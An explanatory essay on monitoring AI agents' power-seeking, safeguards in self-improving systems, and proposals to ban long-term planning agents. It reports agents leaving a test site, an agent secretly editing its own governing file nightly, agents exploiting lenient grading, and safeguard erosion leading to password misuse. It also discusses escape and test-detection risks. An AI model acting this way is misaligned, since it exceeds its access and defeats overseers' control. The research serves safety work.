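Nobody can count all the states a software agent could reach, so an operator would have to count proxies such as passwords, permissions, machines, scheduled jobs and money. An agent that has to correct one page of a company's website might need write access to a single folder and a dollar's worth of computing time. If it finishes with an administrator's password and a program that runs every night, it has gained more than the task required. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that an agent with more access can do more harm if it acts wrongly or exceeds its instructions.

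### Estimating empowerment from an agent's records

A monitor that measured an agent's control over its surroundings would not need a list of forbidden actions. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, built an estimator of this kind, called EELMA. From records of what an agent read and did, it estimates effective empowerment, the control that the agent's actual behaviour exerts:

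effective empowerment = average of log₂ [P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state)]

The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. Suppose an agent chooses each of four doors equally often and always ends up in the room behind the door it chose. An observer who doesn't know the choice gives the room the agent ends up in a probability of 1/4, and an observer who knows the choice gives it a probability of 1. The ratio is 4, so the agent has 2 bits of influence. If all four doors led to the same room, the ratio would be 1 and the agent would have 0 bits of influence.

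These probabilities are hard to calculate from text, because two differently worded descriptions may refer to the same state. EELMA first uses a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Neural networks then learn to pick out the actual later outcome from decoys taken from other runs. They do this both with and without the agent's action as an input, and the estimate is how much higher the true outcome scores when the action is included.

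Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games small enough for a direct calculation: a five-by-five grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between rods. EELMA's estimates put states in a similar order to the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In the grid, an agent shut in by fixed boxes scored lowest, an agent with an open route scored higher, and an agent that could push the boxes scored highest. When the researchers varied the wording of the descriptions, EELMA's typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for a method that treated each wording as a separate state.

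The next experiments used WebArena, a set of mock websites for testing agents. On three of the four sites, models with more empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. In simulated airline customer service, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 for the smallest model to 0.74 for the largest.

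The most relevant result for monitoring comes from a version of the shop-administration site without an automatic log-in. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in before it could start work. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid log-in details scored an average of 0.27 bits of estimated empowerment, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (True empowerment is never negative, but the estimate can be.) Nobody had labelled logging in as important, and the agent earned no reward for it. Logging in scored highly because the agent could control much more of the site afterwards. Song and colleagues call such steps pivotal moments and suggest using the score to detect an agent that takes over administrator privileges.

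### Competence and overreach can score the same

In that experiment, logging in was part of the task. An agent that logged in with a password it had no right to use would probably score about the same, because the formula does not account for permission.

High scores had other causes too. On the mock version of Reddit, one model did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as better models because, in 40% of its runs, it left the test site for real websites, where it found many new pages unrelated to the task. In simulated customer service for a shop, the smallest models scored highest because they kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. An operator would want an alarm for the agent that left its test site, but not for the necessary log-in or the error messages.

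Because agents rarely overstepped in the tests published in 2026, most alarms would probably be false. If 10 tasks in 1,000 involve overreach, and a monitor flags all of them along with 10% of the rest, 99 of its 109 alarms are false. Alarms are therefore more useful for choosing which steps to examine than as proof of misconduct. A reviewer can check whether each flagged step used more access than the task needed.

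That comparison also covers permissions an agent holds but hasn't used, which effective empowerment doesn't measure. Song and colleagues add that their score doesn't capture an agent's indirect influence on others' beliefs and decisions.

### Safeguards for systems that keep changing

If a system keeps rewriting itself, a list of the access it needs and a certificate of its safety both soon go out of date. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend assessing open-ended systems throughout their operation, with tests that change as the systems do. They also recommend red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures) for the whole process of change, not just for one version.

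People can't inspect everything that such a system produces, so Sheth and colleagues suggest layers of oversight. Automatic monitors that use little compute would screen every output and pass the doubtful ones to more capable monitors or to people. If a system produced 10,000 designs a day and the first layer passed on 1%, reviewers would have 100 a day to check. They would never see the designs that the first layer cleared, so any harmful design it missed would get through.

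Adaptive constraints would keep the search close to behaviour already known to be safe, and let it move further away as reviewers learn more. A complexity budget would limit how much each new product can differ from the last, so that people can keep up. But a program allowed to grow by 5% per round can be 2.65 times its original size after 20 rounds, so reviewers also need to compare the current version with the last one they examined in full.

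Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system reached a result. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported case in which an agent running on OpenClaw, the software from the inbox incident, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. Nobody noticed the change in the agent's behaviour for two weeks. Comparing that file with an approved copy every day would have revealed the first addition within a day.

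Sheth and colleagues present these ideas as directions for research, not finished solutions. One idea is an overseer that evolves alongside the system. The overseer may itself be open-ended, in which case people would have to keep reassessing it too. Several properties that make frontier AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

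### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a self-improving research agent with some of these limits built in. Ganesan, an independent researcher, ran it in October 2026 on problems whose answers a program can check. It improved on the best published results for four open problems in quantum information.

In the system Ganesan describes, agents may propose edits to the "genome", which includes their prompts, tools, skills, memory and the procedure for making further edits. They can't write to the kernel, which holds the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the budget and the rules for accepting edits. Anything that would let an agent change its own score belongs in the kernel.

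The kernel scores each solution in a separate sandbox and does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. Agents see a public score, but if a task has hidden data, the score on that data decides the result. The kernel also ends any run whose model costs reach a cap, which is $4 by default. Ganesan added the cap after a single run cost $7.15 and pushed a $10 session to $13.88.

The kernel also tests each edit to the genome on two sets of tasks. It rejects the edit if either score falls by more than 0.03 or if the edited version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the kernel treats this as an anomaly and holds the edit until a person reviews it. This precaution is sensible because a sudden jump may come from a faulty test.

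The system has hardly tested these conditions. It tried to adopt only one edit, a set of four lessons from its own earlier runs. The edit raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but made the agent 2.02 times as expensive, so the kernel rejected it. The original genome therefore produced all the discoveries, and no edit came near the threshold for human review.

Agents exploited lenient rules in the fixed grading four times, usually within a single round. One agent searching for planets submitted 240 single dips in starlight as discoveries after writing in its notebook that such events earned unlimited extra credit. In two of the four cases, the agents' own reports revealed the exploit before Ganesan found it in the scores. Ganesan credits hidden data and deliberate attempts to break the scoring programs, not better instructions, with keeping the results trustworthy.

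A scoring program can be wrong even when it is out of an agent's reach. In a later mode, agents also wrote the scoring programs, and other agents and the kernel checked them. One program ranked worse solutions above better ones, and none of the checks caught it. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape a sandbox or read hidden data, but did not search the records systematically for one.

### How acceptance tests lose safeguards

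Many self-improving systems accept a change if the new version scores better than the old one. Liu and Long (2026) show in *Masked Erosion* how accepting changes this way can remove safeguards without any visible increase in harm. They studied agents that rewrite the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed language model. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) call these parts the scaffold in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, and point out that changing it is usually faster and easier to reverse than changing the model.

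Suppose a scaffold contains two rules, either of which is enough to stop an agent from using another person's password. Deleting one has no visible effect, because the other still works. Deleting both lets the agent use the password. The scaffold's margin, which So and colleagues define as the smallest number of deletions that would make it unsafe, falls from 2 to 1 after the first deletion, although the measured harm stays the same.

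In a simulated set of apps, the researchers gave an agent four written safeguards against misusing passwords. They counted a version of the agent's scaffold as protected if it caused harm in at most 5% of risky tasks. Two of the safeguards were each enough to meet this standard alone, so the starting scaffold had a margin of 2. In each round, one safeguard was proposed for deletion, and the researchers compared different rules for accepting the deletion.

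| A change is accepted if the new version | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Password misuse under a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Solves more tasks, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Solves more tasks and passes a 120-run harm audit | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Solves more tasks and stays protected without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
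| Solves significantly more tasks by a statistical test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Small batches of tasks give little evidence about whether a safeguard has been lost. If deleting a safeguard leaves the harm rate on risky tasks at 5% or below, a batch with four risky tasks has at most a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% chance of showing any harm. Larger audits kept the systems safe under the original model but did not preserve the safety margin.

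The loss mattered when the researchers ran the final scaffolds with a weaker model, which depended mainly on one safeguard. In one case, a scaffold that had passed its harm checks led to misuse in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with the weaker one. With two stronger models, the rate was at most 5%. An operator who switches to a cheaper model therefore needs to test the safeguards again.

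The statistical test did best in these apps because the safeguards had almost no effect on how many tasks the agent solved, so most removals that were accepted had passed by chance. When a safeguard does slow the agent down, removing it brings a real gain, which a more sensitive test is more likely to detect. In a second simulated environment, So and colleagues showed this with a safeguard that required the agent to ask before deleting anything. When that safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six loops that tested changes on 20 tasks stayed protected, while all six that used 40 tasks lost their protection.

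The rules for accepting changes in these loops rewarded finished tasks, and some safeguards got in the way of finishing them. No part of the loops had fewer constraints as a goal.

One remedy is to put the safeguards where the loop can't edit them. In four loops, a language model rewrote the scaffold freely, but the researchers restored the safety text every time. The final versions kept all the safeguards, solved more tasks than those from other free-rewriting loops, and misused passwords in only 1.9% of runs with the weaker model. Restoring the text protects its wording but not necessarily the behaviour, since new text elsewhere may conflict with it. Another remedy is to test each new version with each safeguard removed in turn. This kept every loop protected in both environments, but it reduced task success by 35 percentage points in the second because it preserved safeguards that hindered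 the tasks.

Because So and colleagues planted most of the deletions themselves, their results don't show how often real systems lose safeguards in this way. When they ran GEPA, an existing optimiser that proposes its own edits, all three final versions kept the password rules word for word. The weaker model still misused passwords with two of these versions, because GEPA had rewritten a nearby note as an instruction to log in with whatever details were stored there.

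### Restricting long-term planning agents

All these safeguards assume that people can build a system first and then test it safely. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) rejects that assumption for the most capable planners. It proposes that governments prohibit developers from building such systems, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

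The proposal covers long-term planning agents, which choose the plans they expect to best serve a given goal over a long time horizon. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained why these agents are difficult to test. Giving a capable agent a real chance to escape control is dangerous, because it might succeed. A staged test is informative only if the agent believes it is real. Years of good results with weaker agents would therefore provide little evidence of how an agent that could recognize a staged test would behave.

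To enforce the ban, regulators would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimate the computing power required to train such an agent. Anything trained with less would be exempt. Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, on the grounds that an imitator is about as capable as the people it imitates. Governments could relax the ban once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

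The definition covers a far-sighted agent that keeps its options open as a means to a goal, and probably one whose goal is to have options. It fits open-ended search poorly, because such a search may have no given goal. Cohen's own design for an AI that cares only about reward earned inside a sealed room would fall outside the definition if the episodes were short. Cohen thinks this design could be built but would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy.

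Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some harmless agents, because nobody can yet define precisely which agents are dangerous. Computing power is also only a rough guide to what an agent can do. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that rules based on computational scale miss agents that gain their abilities from computation during use. The paper proposes regulating agents by how far they operate autonomously.

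Another objection is that the whole danger is speculative. Cohen replies that advanced agents trained by reinforcement learning will be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward requires removing threats to it. Cohen complains that many academics dismiss this argument as speculation without finding fault with either step. The philosophers' objections to other predictions of power-seeking also apply here, since removing threats can leave an agent worse off. These objections weaken the prediction, but they don't show that anyone could safely test an agent for which it was true.

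The think tank IFP, writing about the automation of AI research, sets out criteria that count partly for and partly against such a ban. It favours policies that focus on serious and irreversible harms, as this ban does. It also wants policies that are worthwhile even if the feared risks prove unlikely, that don't put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and that don't create a regulator someone is likely to misuse. A ban in one country could fail all three tests. Cohen suggests treaties and limits on other countries' access to the necessary resources, but concedes that a sufficient law may not be politically feasible yet. In the meantime, Cohen would support export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests. Sheth and colleagues also ask for less than a ban, calling for mandatory audits of sufficiently capable open-ended systems.

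As of early December 2026, no known law had adopted the proposal. California's SB 1047, which Cohen discussed in the interview, concerned mass casualties and damage of at least half a billion dollars. Cohen said the bill was not really about losing control of AI, and the state's governor vetoed it later that month. In Britain, AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. That access is limited, and according to a letter AISI published in September 2026, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos 5.1 model within the US. Inc. Russia reports that AISI planned to publish voluntary draft industry standards within weeks of a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. Developers still decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether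 they keep to their own limits.
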